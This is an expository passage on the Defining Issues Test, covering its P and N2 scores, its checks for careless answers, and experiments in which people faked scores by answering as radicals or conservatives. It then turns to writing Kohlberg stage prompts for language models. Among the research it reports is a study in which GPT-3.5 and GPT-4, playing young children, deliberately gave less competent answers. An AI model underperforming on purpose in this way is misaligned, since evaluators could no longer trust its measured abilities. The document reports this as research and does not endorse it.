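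The person taking the test first marks on a seven-point scale how strongly he or she favours taking the food. The person then rates the importance, from great to none, of twelve questions that someone thinking about the problem might consider, and finally ranks the four most important. The choice of action does not count towards either of the main scores, just as Kohlberg's scorers did not assign a stage to a yes or no answer.

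One of the twelve questions is whether the community's laws should be upheld, which is a Stage 4 concern. Another is whether a loving father would naturally steal for his family, which fits Stage 3. A third, "What values are going to be the basis for social cooperation?", looks postconventional. Rest and colleagues printed the story without its scoring key, so these labels are inferred from the stage definitions.

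The questions are deliberately short and do not argue for either side. According to the University of Alabama page on the test, each contains just enough of an argument for people to fill in the rest from ideas they already have. Someone who often thinks about what makes a society fair will see why the question about social cooperation matters, while someone who doesn't may find it vague and rate it low.

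### The P score

For each story, the consideration a person ranks first gets four points, and the next three get three, two and one. The P score is the percentage of points across all stories that go to postconventional considerations.

Suppose that Ruth, whose interview came out at Stage 3/4, takes the DIT-2. In the famine story she puts the question about social cooperation first and the one about upholding the law second. Third is a question about whether laws are getting in the way of people's most basic claims, and the loving father is fourth. If her first and third choices are the postconventional ones, she gets 4 + 2 = 6 points. If she gets 3, 4, 0 and 7 points in the other stories, her score is:

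P = 100 × (6 + 3 + 4 + 0 + 7) / 50 = 40

The DIT-1 has six stories, so its total is 60 points instead of 50. Its highest possible P score is 95, because some stories have fewer than four postconventional considerations to rank.

### Adding the ratings: the N2 index

The P score does not use the ratings that every participant has to supply. Rest and his co-workers saw the drawback of this when they re-examined an ethics programme for dental students. By the end of the programme, the students ranked postconventional considerations higher and were more willing to reject considerations from Stages 2 and 3, but the P score measured only the first of these changes.

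The N2 index combines the two. Before a final rescaling, it is:

N2 = ranking part + 3 × (H − L) / s

The ranking part is almost the same as the P score. H is the person's average rating of the Stage 5 and 6 considerations, L is the average for Stages 2 and 3, and s is the standard deviation of all these ratings. Dividing by s keeps people from scoring higher merely because they use the ends of the scale. Higher numbers have to mean greater importance, so anyone working from the printed famine story, where 1 means great importance and 5 means none, must reverse the ratings first.

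If Ruth's averages are 4.1 and 2.6 and her standard deviation is 1.2, the fraction is 1.25, and three times that is 3.75. Rest and colleagues chose the weight of three to give the rankings and ratings about equal influence. That makes sense only if the ranking part is on a scale of about 0 to 10, like Ruth's average of 4 points per story, rather than a percentage, like her 40. On the smaller scale, her total is 4 + 3.75 = 7.75. The last step rescales the totals to match the mean and standard deviation of P scores in a reference sample of 1,115 people, which makes the two scores easy to compare.

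Rest and colleagues compared the P and N2 scores on data from well-known earlier studies. N2 was better at telling education groups apart and detecting the effects of ethics teaching, while P was slightly better at predicting attitudes to law and order. The two scores correlate at about .95, so they will usually rank people in nearly the same order. Rest's group had tried dozens of other formulas on these data before settling on N2, so some of its advantage could be luck.

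### Lofty nonsense and careless answers

Some people choose whatever sounds most impressive. To catch them, the test includes items that sound learned but mean nothing, such as "Is the epitome of eating reconcilable with the culpability of stealing?" Scorers add up the ranking points a person gives to these items and discard the whole answer sheet if the total on the DIT-2 is more than ten. This check could also be useful with language models, since a model instructed to reason at a high stage might simply favour elevated vocabulary.

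Another check compares the ratings with the rankings. If someone ranks the law first but has rated two other considerations as more important, each contradiction counts as four points. Contradictions involving the second, third and fourth choices count as three, two and one. A total above 200 invalidates the answer sheet. Scorers also discard it if more than six rankings are missing, or if the person gives at least eleven of the twelve considerations the same rating in two or more stories.

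Rest and colleagues found these limits by trial and error. They made fake answer sheets, some from a table of random numbers and others by filling in bubbles in the shape of a Christmas tree, as a few real participants had done. They then looked for limits that excluded all the fake sheets without excluding many real ones.

In a sample of 200 people, the older checks removed 46, including 58 percent of the ninth-graders, while the new ones removed eight. Losing so many of the youngest participants narrowed the range of scores and weakened the correlations with education.

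Such checks are necessary because a low score is hard to interpret by itself. If three of the twelve considerations in each story are postconventional, a person who ranks them at random will average a P score of 25, close to the 23.0 average of the ninth-graders who passed the old checks.

### Evidence that the scores mean something

The same 200 people took both the DIT-1 and the DIT-2, so the study also shows how the two versions compare. The averages below exclude the discarded answer sheets.

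| Group | People tested | Average P score, DIT-1 | Average N2 score, DIT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth grade | 47 | 23.0 | 20.5 |
| New college students | 35 | 28.7 | 30.6 |
| College seniors | 65 | 33.7 | 40.4 |
| Graduate and professional students | 53 | 53.9 | 53.3 |

N2 scores on the DIT-2 correlated at .69 with level of education and .56 with age, compared with .62 and .52 for P scores on the DIT-1. When Rest and colleagues scored both versions with N2, the two correlated at .79, about the same as the correlation when people take the DIT-1 twice. The five new stories also had reasonably good internal consistency, at .81 out of a maximum of 1.

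Rest and his co-workers were surprised to find that the new stories contributed almost nothing to the improvement. With N2 and the new checks, the old DIT-1 correlated with education at .68. This supports the new scoring better than the earlier comparison does, because these data were not used to choose the formula. It also means that researchers can write new dilemmas without losing much, which helps if they suspect that a language model's training data included a lot about Heinz.

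However, the table compares different people, and its most educated group was an odd mixture of 37 dental students, 13 seminary students and three doctoral students in moral philosophy. Studies that follow the same people over time are more convincing evidence of development. *Alchemy and Beyond* includes a sample of 263 college students whose average P score on the DIT-1 rose from 35.8 in their first year to 45.8 in their last. In a smaller ten-year study of 49 people, scores rose among those who had not gone to college as well as those who had.

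The order of the stages also has some support. *Stages of moral judgment development* applies item response theory, a statistical method that relates people's answers to an underlying scale, to 55,319 cases and finds that the order of the stages in the data fits the theory well.

To check whether people understand the considerations they rank highly, Rest's group gave some participants a separate test in which they read a paragraph containing a moral argument and chose the sentence that best captured it. Among 140 students ranging from junior high to graduate school, P scores correlated with this test at .67. Among 96 adults aged 25 to 28, the correlation was only .34, although correlations tend to be lower in groups whose members are alike. People with high P scores generally understand moral arguments better, but a high score doesn't guarantee that a particular person does.

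Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow argued in 1995 that the DIT is just another measure of verbal ability. Rest and colleagues replied that DIT scores still correlated with moral comprehension at .51 after controlling for scores on a general aptitude test. This evidence is not very strong, because a comprehension test also requires verbal skill. They also found that, with aptitude controlled, DIT scores correlated at .36 with support for civil liberties. This result is more persuasive, because it is harder to see why a good vocabulary would produce it.

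The DIT-2 study also gave participants a questionnaire on civil liberties, such as free speech and the rights of accused people. N2 scores correlated with the questionnaire at .50, and at .51 after controlling for religious fundamentalism and self-rated conservatism. Controlling for education instead reduced the correlation to .28, so education accounts for part of the relationship. Han (2023), in *Validating the behavioral Defining Issues Test*, mentions continuing concerns that political views bias the test. Other researchers have examined this possibility by asking people to answer as someone else.

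*Moral reasoning development* (Gungordu, Nabizadehchianeh and colleagues, 2024) provides the latest norms, based on DIT-2 results collected between 2011 and 2020 from 73,740 people aged 12 to 95. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development at the University of Alabama, which maintains the database, describes the norms as the first update in 14 years. Scores generally rose with education, but less consistently than in the table of 200 people.

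Women had higher postconventional and N2 scores than men at every level of education and in every age group, the opposite of the bias that Gilligan suspected in the interview. The difference may be small, since even tiny differences can show up in a sample this large. In an earlier review, gender accounted for less than half a percent of the variation in DIT scores. *Measuring Moral Reasoning using Moral Dilemmas*, by Choi, Han and colleagues, found no bias towards either sex in the individual questions of a shorter version. However, its 353 participants were all college students, and most were women.

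### From six stages to three schemas

Rest and his co-workers originally sorted the considerations by Kohlberg's stages. They later ran a factor analysis on more than 44,000 answer sheets to find which considerations people tend to treat alike. The considerations fell into three groups, one for Stages 2 and 3, one for Stage 4, and one for Stages 5 and 6.

They called the three ways of thinking schemas, a term from cognitive psychology for general patterns that people build from experience and use to make sense of new situations. Someone with a schema for restaurants knows roughly what will happen in one they have never visited. A moral schema similarly helps a person see what is at stake in an unfamiliar dilemma.

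In the personal interest schema, people consider what each person in the story stands to gain or lose, including those the main character loves. They do not yet consider how a whole society can cooperate. People who use the maintaining norms schema do, and they believe strangers need clear rules that apply to everyone. They also believe citizens must do their duty and obey authority to prevent chaos. In the postconventional schema, people expect rules to serve ideals that others can share and question. They recognize that a law may be unfair even when officials apply it equally to everybody.

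Stage 1 has no schema of its own because the test requires the reading ability of a twelve-year-old, and by that age people have mostly stopped reasoning at that stage. Stages 2 and 3 may be separate in childhood, but the DIT can't show whether they are, because older participants regard both as ways of thinking they have outgrown.

The postconventional schema is broader than Kohlberg's highest stages. Rest and colleagues did not want to depend on Rawls, so their definition also covers libertarians, communitarians and most other modern moral philosophers. It excludes anyone who bases a duty on God's will and does not allow others to question it.

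This exclusion is open to dispute. Richards and Davison argued that dozens of the test's considerations are in the wrong category for conservative religious people. Rest and colleagues answered that badly wrong categories would not produce such orderly results. That is a reasonable defence of the test as a whole, but the categories could work well for most people and still misrepresent a religious minority.

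Rest and his co-workers replaced Kohlberg's stages with three schemas and dropped two of his main claims, that people advance one stage at a time and that they apply a single way of thinking to everything. In the schema account, a person has several ways of thinking at once and develops by gradually using the later ones more and the earlier ones less. Rest and his co-workers kept the idea that the schemas come in a developmental order and that the later ones are better.

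They also found, in a sample of over 40,000, that people who clearly favoured one schema were less likely to say they couldn't decide what the character should do, and that their ratings agreed better with their rankings. People who leaned towards the postconventional schema but still relied heavily on the others were less consistent than people who firmly favoured maintaining norms, even though they were, on average, older and better educated. If the DIT measured only verbal ability, we would expect the better-educated group to be more consistent.

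### Reading a score

A DIT score describes how a person divides preferences among several kinds of consideration. Like the interview's weighted average, the P score can be the same for different mixtures. Ruth might have given 50 percent of her points to maintaining norms and 10 percent to personal interest, while someone else with a P score of 40 did the reverse. N2 may separate them because it takes account of how low a person rates personal interest considerations, but quite different mixtures can still produce the same N2 score. To show the difference, a researcher has to report all three schema scores.

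Even high scorers divide their points among different kinds of considerations. The graduate and professional students in the 1999 study gave an average of 54 percent of their DIT-1 points to postconventional considerations and the rest to others, so it would be misleading to say that these students were "at Stage 5".

If a researcher instructs a language model to reason at Stage 3 and its personal interest score goes up, the instruction has changed what the model ranks highly. But the score would also have gone up if the model had started to reason at Stage 2. To tell Stage 3 reasoning from Stage 2, the researcher needs the model to give its reasons in its own words.

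## Experiments in which people answer as someone else

In 1983 the psychologists Emler, Renwick and Malone asked university students to take the Defining Issues Test twice, once as themselves and once as either a political radical or an extreme conservative. Their experiment closely resembles giving a language model a stage prompt, because only the instruction changed between the two tests. It also started a long dispute over what the test measures.

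### Playing a radical or a conservative

Emler and the psychologist Robert Hogan accepted that children develop through roughly the first three stages but denied that adults develop from Stage 4 to Stage 5. Kunka (1985) explains in *Sociopolitical Orientation and Self-Presentation in the Measurement of Moral Judgement* that they thought these two stages were rival political outlooks. In their view, Stage 4 reflected conservatives' concern for order and established rules, Stage 5 reflected liberals' concern for rights, and Kohlberg had put his own liberal outlook at the top. They complained that he had "a theory of how to get to stage 6" but no evidence that people who keep developing get there.

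The students first described themselves as left-wing, moderate or right-wing. If postconventional reasoning is a later stage of development, people who reason at Stage 4 should have trouble reproducing it, while people at Stage 5 should easily reproduce Stage 4. If Stage 4 and Stage 5 reasoning are instead political outlooks, each side should be able to imitate the other. The right-wing students were the important group because the two views predict different results for them.

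Left-wing students began with higher P scores and right-wing students with higher Stage 4 scores. All three groups raised their P scores to the same level when they answered as a radical and lowered them to the same level when they answered as a conservative. Their Stage 4 scores moved in the opposite direction each time. In *Bildung versus Sozialisation I* ("Education versus Socialization"), the German psychologist Georg Lind reworked the published statistics and expressed the effect of the instruction as a correlation of .67 for right-wingers imitating the left and .82 for left-wingers imitating the right. The instruction clearly raised P scores, though it was a little less effective at raising them than at lowering them.

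Meehan, Woll and Abbott had found the same pattern in 1979 with a different test, Hogan's Survey of Ethical Attitudes. They told people to answer as if they were applying for a job with a conservative or a liberal organisation, and the scores moved in the expected direction under both instructions.

Markoulis (1989), in *Political involvement and socio-moral reasoning*, tested 75 politically active students and graduates in a different political culture, because students with weak political views might find it easy to adopt different ones. The participants answered from their own perspective and from a contrasting one, and the results again supported Emler. Markoulis cautioned that people may be able to tell two kinds of moral argument apart without understanding either.

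### Accounting students and a failed replication

Many studies of accountants' ethics use the Defining Issues Test, so researchers in that field had a practical reason to ask whether it favours liberals. In 1998, Fisher and Sweeney gave the test to 112 accounting students, then gave it again two weeks later and asked them to answer as an "extremely liberal" or an "extremely conservative" person. P scores rose when students answered as a liberal and fell when they answered as a conservative. Fisher and Sweeney got nearly the same result with another 137 students, and a separate experiment in *Morality vs. ideology* (2002) also pointed to political bias in the test.

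Bernardi, Bean and Massey (2004), in *The influence of political ideology on DIT scores*, did not reproduce the effect. Their 115 business students also took the test twice, two to three weeks apart, with the same kind of instruction. Conservatives who answered as liberals rose from an average P score of 26.0 to 26.8. Moderates who answered as liberals fell from 31.0 to 28.7, and moderates who answered as conservatives rose from 25.5 to 26.9. None of the changes was statistically significant, including the largest, a rise from 25.4 to 30.4 among liberals told to be extremely liberal.

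Bernardi and colleagues distrusted Fisher and Sweeney's seven-point scale of political views because only people who chose the exact middle counted as moderates. They used a nine-point scale instead, with three points for each group. Their criticism of the labels is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the failed replication, because they also sorted their own students by Fisher and Sweeney's rule and still found no effect.

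There are other reasons to give this result less weight. The students averaged 27.4 as themselves, not far above the 25 that random ranking would produce, so there was little room for an instruction to lower the score. There is also probably a mistake in either this paper or an earlier conference paper, *DIT scores and political ideology* (Bean, Bernardi and Massey, 2001), which reported on 98 students. The average P scores in all six subgroups are almost identical in the two papers, although the later one added seventeen people across five of the subgroups, which should have changed the averages. On balance, the evidence still favours Emler's finding that people can move their scores in both directions by adopting a political role.

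### Being told to answer better

People are much worse at raising their scores when told to be more moral without being told whom to imitate. McGeorge (1975) had people take the test twice, once under ordinary instructions and once while trying to show either the highest or the lowest level of moral judgement they could. Those who tried to look worse lowered their scores, whichever instructions came first, but those who tried to look better scored no higher than usual.

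Rest took this as evidence for the cognitive reading of the test, which holds that people can imitate the stages they have passed through but not the stages ahead of them. *Moral Development and the Ability to Fake in a Moral Judgment Test* (Hau, 1990) reached the same conclusion with Chinese junior high school pupils. Hau told them to pretend to be someone with high or low principles of justice, and found that they could not fake high. These pupils were younger than the participants in the political experiments, and on Kohlberg's theory few of them would have reached Stage 5. That makes the study a better test of the cognitive reading than one with university students, who may already understand stages higher than the ones they prefer.

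Emler had a simpler explanation for McGeorge's result. People taking the test under the usual instructions already rank highest the considerations they think are best, so being told to give the best answers doesn't change their task. A conservative who thinks upholding the law is the most important consideration will put it first both times. Meehan and colleagues had seen something similar when they told 25 people taking Hogan's survey only to make a good impression. Twelve raised their scores, eight lowered them and five stayed the same, presumably because they disagreed about what a good answer was.

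Yussen's (1976) results fit Emler's explanation better than Rest's. Yussen asked people to answer the Defining Issues Test as an "average philosopher" would, and their P scores rose. Rest replied that they had merely matched the abstract wording of the postconventional considerations to their idea of how philosophers talk. Rest may well be right, but Kunka points out that this reply fits poorly with Rest's other claims. Rest had taken people's preference for the highest arguments as a sign that they sense these arguments are better before they can use them. If so, McGeorge's participants should also have been able to pick out those arguments.

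In 2001, Fisher and Sweeney gave some of 221 accounting students a more specific instruction. They told these students that the test measured moral judgement and asked them to "identify the statements designed to represent the highest level of moral judgment". The other students took the test normally, and among them liberals scored well above everyone else. Among students given the instruction, the difference between political groups disappeared. Conservatives given the instruction scored higher than conservatives who took the test normally. Liberals given it scored somewhat lower than other liberals, though the evidence for this drop was weak. It seems that many conservatives can recognise a postconventional consideration but score lower because they rank something else above it when answering for themselves.

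The wording of the instruction explains most of these results. "Radical" and "philosopher" each bring to mind a kind of person with known opinions and a known way of speaking that people can imitate. When asked for "the highest level of moral judgement", people can rely only on their own idea of what is moral.

### Expressing an identity or reaching a stage

Hogan argues that role instructions work because people always present themselves to somebody when they take a test, as they do in conversation. Under ordinary instructions, they show an imagined reader the kind of person they would like to seem. If the instructions name a different audience or identity, they adjust. In this view, people with high P scores are telling others that they are liberals, and anyone familiar with liberals can produce such a score. Emler and colleagues concluded that moral reasoning and political attitudes were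 "by and large one and the same thing".

Thornton and Thornton defended the cognitive reading in 1983. They argued that right-wing students could pick out a radical's answers from superficial clues, such as fancy, vague wording or a hint of doubt about the social order, without understanding the arguments. Kunka thinks such doubt is hardly a superficial clue, since questioning the social order is a large part of postconventional reasoning. But Kunka also concedes that the students may have relied on political stereotypes. A conservative can know that a radical would worry about whether a law is fair without knowing why.

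This defence is plausible and saves Kohlberg's theory, but it makes an individual's test score less trustworthy. If a conservative can choose the right considerations from a stereotype, so can a liberal who is answering sincerely. Some people with high P scores may therefore have picked up liberal attitudes from their friends without ever thinking about the reasons for them.

### Understanding the stages above one's own

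Asking people to put a stage's arguments into their own words is a better test of whether they understand it. Rest, Turiel and Kohlberg began such work in 1969, and in 1973 Rest published a further study comparing the stages people used in an interview with the stages they could understand. Most participants understood their own main stage and those below it. About half understood at least one stage above it, and these were mainly people who already used some higher-stage reasoning.

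Emler and the Thorntons drew opposite conclusions from Rest's figures. Emler classified people by their main stage and found that 4 of the 12 at Stage 4 understood postconventional arguments, compared with 3 of the 6 at Stage 5, which is not much of a difference for groups this small. The Thorntons classified people by the highest stage they used. Of the 16 who never went above Stage 4, only one understood postconventional arguments. Of the 15 people who understood them, 12 used such reasoning at least occasionally.

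The Thorntons' count seems fairer, since a person whose main stage is 4 may still give some Stage 5 reasons and so shouldn't count as never having reached Stage 5. But Kunka raises two doubts about this count. First, Rest used Kohlberg's early scoring system, and the stricter later one would probably have moved some of the people who understood postconventional arguments down to Stage 4. Second, the researchers who judged whether a participant had understood an argument accepted Kohlberg's theory. A conservative might say that they had only a shallow grasp of the conservative position and marked their own side's paraphrases too generously.

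A useful test of comprehension must also allow for people who explain an argument correctly and then reject it. If understanding a postconventional argument includes seeing that it is better than a Stage 4 argument, then nobody who disagrees with it can count as understanding it, and no experiment could show that the theory is wrong.

### Lind's version with a different test

Emler had concluded that the Defining Issues Test does not measure an ability and that moral judgement does not depend on one. Lind noticed that if the first conclusion is right, the experiment cannot support the second, because it used a test that doesn't measure ability. He therefore repeated the experiment with the Moral Judgment Test. People taking this test rate arguments for and against their own decision about a dilemma. Scores run from 0 to 100, and people score well if their ratings depend more on the quality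 of an argument than on which side it supports.

Lind tested 53 students and educated adults aged 19 to 65, who first answered as themselves. Lind then randomly assigned each to answer as a left-wing or a right-wing person.

| Own politics | Answering as | People | Average as themselves | Average in the role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left-winger | 8 | 36.3 | 18.1 |
| Left | Right-winger | 10 | 38.6 | 10.5 |
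| Moderate | Left-winger | 9 | 25.4 | 17.2 |
| Moderate | Right-winger | 8 | 34.2 | 18.4 |
| Right | Left-winger | 10 | 25.5 | 8.8 |
| Right | Right-winger | 8 | 27.0 | 6.0 |

Left-wingers scored higher than right-wingers when both answered as themselves. When right-wingers imitated the left, their scores fell instead of rising. Lind concluded that people can imitate moral attitudes but not moral ability.

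The table also supports a less flattering explanation, that the role-playing itself lowered the scores. Scores fell in every group, including left-wingers who answered as left-wingers and right-wingers who answered as right-wingers, and these people can't have lacked the ability to reason like themselves. More likely, people asked to play a partisan approve of every argument on that side and reject every argument on the other, which lowers their scores on the test. The left-wingers also imitated the right inaccurately, scoring 10.5 in the role, while real right-wingers averaged about 25. With only eight to ten people in each group, the experiment mainly shows that people who play a political type exaggerate its views and judge arguments less carefully than they otherwise would.

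### The reply from Rest's group

Rest and his co-workers acknowledged that politics and test scores are related. Narvaez, Getz and colleagues (1999), in *Individual Moral Judgment and Cultural Ideologies*, mention 37 significant correlations between Defining Issues Test scores and liberal attitudes, usually between .40 and .60. Their explanation is that people who move from maintaining norms to postconventional thinking stop supporting authority unconditionally, and then tend to find liberal positions more congenial. *Political orientation, political reasoning and sociomoral judgment*, a review of this research, also treats stage change as one influence on political beliefs.

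Their postconventional schema is broader than Kohlberg's highest stages, so a conservative can also be postconventional, and people can use such reasoning to criticise injustices on the left as well as the right. Most of the experiments gave people no chance to show this, because they asked them to answer as an extreme conservative or an extreme liberal, and never as a thoughtful conservative who wants laws to be judged by shared ideals.

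To show that moral judgement and ideology are different things, Narvaez and colleagues surveyed 96 members of two churches of similar size in the same neighbourhood of Minneapolis and St Paul. One was a liberal United Church of Christ congregation and the other a conservative Baptist one. They measured the members' religious beliefs, political identity and moral judgement, and used all three to predict their opinions on human rights, including free speech and abortion. The combined correlation was .79, and a second study with a secular sample gave a similar result. This is fairly good evidence that the moral judgement test improves predictions based on political identity, but it doesn't establish that the test does so by measuring a stage of development. The test could also be measuring political outlook in more detail than a single question on a five-point scale.

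The argument about faking continued with Barnett, Evans and Rest in 1995 and a reply from Emler, Palmer-Canton and St. James in 1998. Thoma, Barnett and colleagues (1999), in *What does the DIT measure?*, then conceded that instructions can change people's scores, but argued that this is no direct evidence about whether the test is valid. This is reasonable, because a test that can be faked can still be informative about people who answer as themselves. But when the experimenter has told people how to answer, we can't tell from the score alone whether they reason at a stage or are imitating it well.

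### What each reading predicts for a language model

None of these experiments involved language models, so any implications for stage prompts are inferences. Unlike the participants, a model was trained on text written by people at every stage and never had to develop from one stage to the next.

If Emler is right, a model should be able to raise and lower its P score about equally well, since its training data includes plenty of writing by both radicals and conservatives. Telling it to answer as a radical should raise the score roughly as much as describing Stage 5. An experimenter could test this by asking the model for a postconventional argument from a conservative. If the Stage 5 prompt works mainly by changing the model's political identity, adding the conservative role should lower the P score even though the requested stage is the same.

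The cognitive reading gives a less definite prediction, because Kohlberg assumed that people come to understand each stage by working through the problems of the previous one. A model may have had to learn how Stage 5 arguments work to predict what Stage 5 writers say next, in which case it need not have an upper limit within the six stages. Or it may have learned mostly which phrases go together. It would then imitate Stage 2 well, because arguments about trading favours are simple, but would have more trouble restating a Stage 5 argument in plain words or applying it to an unfamiliar case.

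Under either reading, a model can get a high P score when the prompt names a suitable character. It is more informative to compare what the model ranks highly with what it can explain, separately for a low stage and a high one. A much wider gap at the high stage would favour the cognitive reading.

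## Turning a stage description into a prompt

Small changes to the instructions made a large difference in the role-taking experiments. People asked to answer as a radical raised their P scores, while people asked to show their best moral judgement did not. Wording probably matters at least as much in a stage prompt, because the prompt is a language model's only source of information about what the experimenter wants. Before writing the prompt, the experimenter has to decide how many stages to distinguish, how to convey each one, whether to mention Kohlberg and which tasks the instruction should cover.

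### Six stages or three levels

An experiment with six stages and a control has 21 possible pairwise comparisons, while one with three levels and a control has six. The smaller design needs fewer model runs, and its effects should be easier to detect because levels differ more than neighbouring stages do.

The drawback of prompting by level is that each level covers two different ways of reasoning. A model told to reason "conventionally" about a colleague who took money may talk about loyalty to a friend (Stage 3) or about what would happen to the company if everyone did the same (Stage 4). These reasons often favour opposite choices, so an average over the condition may describe neither way of reasoning.

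The levels also fit badly with the Defining Issues Test, whose personal interest schema groups Stage 3 with Stage 2. A conventional-level prompt that worked perfectly could therefore raise two of the three schema scores, and the experimenter might conclude that the prompt had half failed.

A six-stage design has problems at Stages 1 and 6, because the ranking test has no schema for Stage 1 and the final interview manual has no criteria for Stage 6. *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (2023) divides Stage 5 into Stage 5A, where obligations come from people's voluntary commitment to cooperate, and Stage 5B, which is more concerned with procedures for choosing laws that maximise welfare. A Stage 5 prompt that mentions only agreements or only welfare therefore leaves out part of the stage.

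For most purposes, it seems best to write a separate prompt for each of Stages 2 to 5, and to add Stages 1 and 6 only when the experimenter has a question about them and a way to score the answers. An experimenter can merge the results for Stages 3 and 4 later, but cannot separate them if one prompt combined both stages.

### Describing the stage

The simplest stage prompt is a definition. *Probing the Moral Development* contains a set of definitions short enough to paste into a prompt, though they are there to introduce the theory to readers. Used as instructions, they would blur neighbouring stages. The Stage 1 definition includes self-interest, which is closer to Stage 2, as well as fear of consequences. In the Stage 3 definition, people seek approval and conform to "social (and religious) norms", which could also describe someone at Stage 4.

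In *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models*, Huang, Pi and Mougan (2024) made an early attempt to put a whole moral outlook into a line or two, using ethical theories rather than Kohlberg's stages. Each prompt gave the model an identity, such as "a utilitarian AI assistant", and then added one sentence about the theory. The utilitarian sentence is clear enough because it defines the best action as the one that does the greatest good for the greatest number. The virtue ethics sentence, "You try to take actions that a virtuous person would take", is circular unless the model can already identify the virtues the experimenter has in mind. The deontological sentence makes rightness depend on how well an action "follows norms". Kant, the best-known deontologist, would have objected to this, and a scorer using Kohlberg's theory might place it at Stage 3 or 4, depending on whose norms they are.

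The prompts affected the three models that answered very differently. Huang, Pi and Mougan gave them the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, thirty questions about how much weight a person gives to concerns such as harm, fairness and loyalty. GPT-4o's answers changed most under the utilitarian prompt. Mistral 7B's answers varied the most of the three, with its lowest scores under the utilitarian prompt and its highest under virtue ethics, while Claude 3 Haiku's hardly changed. The researchers suggest that Claude 3 Haiku's moral reasoning was less flexible, but the instruction may have been too short to influence it much. An experimenter can't assume that the same sentence will affect every model equally.

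A usable stage description has to cover what counts as right, the reason for doing right and the social perspective. Describing Stage 3 as "seek approval" covers at most the reason.

### Assigning a persona

A persona is convenient, but it adds content that isn't part of the stage. A priest and a trade union official might both reason at Stage 4, but a model will give them different vocabulary, politics and religion. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) presents a benchmark for measuring how playing a character affects a model's answers to the same moral questionnaire. Researchers who use personas should give each stage several of them, with the same occupations at every stage, so that a difference between Stages 2 and 4 can't be explained by comparing a shopkeeper with a judge.

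Children are probably the worst personas to use, though they are the most tempting. *EMNLP* attaches ages to Kohlberg's levels: up to 9 for the preconventional, 9 to 15 for the conventional, and 15 and over for the postconventional. But few adults reason at Stage 5, and many still give Stage 2 reasons, so these ages don't justify using an eight-year-old persona for Stage 2 or an adult persona for Stage 5.

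A child persona can also lower a model's competence. *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (2023) had models play people of different ages in a simple game of choosing between two options with uncertain rewards. The models' willingness to explore changed with the persona's age, much as it does in humans. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,296 conversations in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played children aged one to six. In one task, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The child has to say where Maxi will look. Real three-year-olds often get this wrong because they don't consider that Maxi didn't see the chocolate move. As the age in the prompt rose, the models gave more correct answers and used more complex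 language.

If a Stage 1 prompt described such a child and the model then did badly on an exam, we could learn nothing about Stage 1 from the low score.

More recent models may not perform below their ability so readily. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) asked six models to take Norwegian reading tests as a typical pupil aged ten or eleven, and reminded them that the pupil might not always be right. Real pupils in grades four to six answered 69 percent of the questions correctly, while the models' averages ranged from 96 to nearly 99 percent. When the researchers asked two models to play a below-average pupil, one largely failed to follow the instruction.

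The two studies used different ages, tasks and models, so they don't contradict each other. Given both results, an experimenter can't know in advance whether a child persona will reduce a model's competence. Even if it doesn't, the model may write like a child, and a scorer may mistake simple sentences for a low stage. Making every persona an adult avoids both problems.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* tested a moral philosopher role, which a prompt writer might use to elicit the highest stages. Models in that role had an average stage of 5.61, compared with 5.20 when they answered the dilemmas directly, but the differences between the paper's prompts were not statistically significant. The models were already near the top of the scale, so the role had little room to raise their scores.

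### Giving sample answers

The experimenter can show the model a few Stage 4 answers instead of describing the stage, and ask it to reason in the same way. Human scorers learn partly from example answers in the interview manual, and examples can convey the form of a reason better than a definition.

A model may copy the wrong part of an example. If all the sample Stage 4 answers condemn Heinz, the model has as much evidence for "oppose stealing" as for "consider what would happen to society". The samples should therefore come in pairs that use the same kind of reason to support opposite choices. They should also cover several topics, excluding the one in the test, and be equally long and well written at each stage. Otherwise the Stage 2 samples tend to be short and crude, and the model copies that style.

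In one condition, Milička and colleagues left the child's age out of the prompt and began it with about a hundred lines of real conversation with a child of that age. GPT-4 then sometimes did better on the tasks than a real child of that age would, so the sample of the child's speech apparently wasn't enough to convey what the child couldn't do.

### Laying down the reasoning steps

A prompt can also set out a procedure. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) contains two procedures that resemble Kohlberg's stages, although its subject is how an AI system could approximate the agreements people would reach if they had time to negotiate.

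In the rule-based version, the model finds the few simplest rules that apply to a case, such as "don't lie", and follows them. If no rule applies, it treats the action as permissible. In the bargaining version, it lists everyone affected and the possible actions, simulates a negotiation in which everyone has perfect information, and recommends what they would agree to.

The rule-based prompt looks like Stage 4, but it omits the Stage 4 reason for respecting rules, that a society or institution depends on them. A child at Stage 1 could carry out every step. The prompt also largely determines the model's choice by opening with the role of an assistant that "ensures that rules are not violated". Levine and colleagues tested it on hard cases in which everybody would benefit if someone broke a common rule, for example by opening a colleague's protected file when nobody could reach the colleague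 to ask. The prompt did poorly because the answer key always favoured breaking the rule.

The bargaining prompt is closer to Stage 5 but differs in two important ways. Its bargainers seek mutual benefit, which by itself could be a Stage 2 trade among many people. The model also has to set aside its earlier assumptions about rights, whereas Stage 5 puts basic rights before any agreement. The prompt scored almost perfectly on both easy and hard cases, which is unsurprising because its instructions and the answer key had the same goal. It also made the models write the most. If one stage prompt has many more steps than another, better answers may come from the extra reasoning rather than the stage.

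Even wording that most people would consider neutral may steer a model. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) wrote four reasoning steps that avoided words such as "duties", "consequences" and "virtues", so as not to suggest an ethical theory. Another model then divided 100 points among five theories for each step. At the third step, which asked for an evaluation "from multiple perspectives", utilitarianism scored highest for all three models in the main study, though its lead was small, with a score of about 28. The researchers acknowledge that the phrase may have suggested weighing costs and benefits.

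In a separate experiment with six OpenAI models, the researchers varied whether the models followed the steps and whether they could combine theories. Models that followed the steps and could draw on any theory agreed with the benchmark answers 60.8 percent of the time. When they followed the steps but had to keep to one theory, agreement fell to 53.4 percent, about the same as without the steps. A stage prompt similarly restricts a model to one way of reasoning, which could lower its accuracy whatever the stage. Experimenters should therefore compare the stages with each other as well as with an unrestricted control.

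### Whether to name Kohlberg

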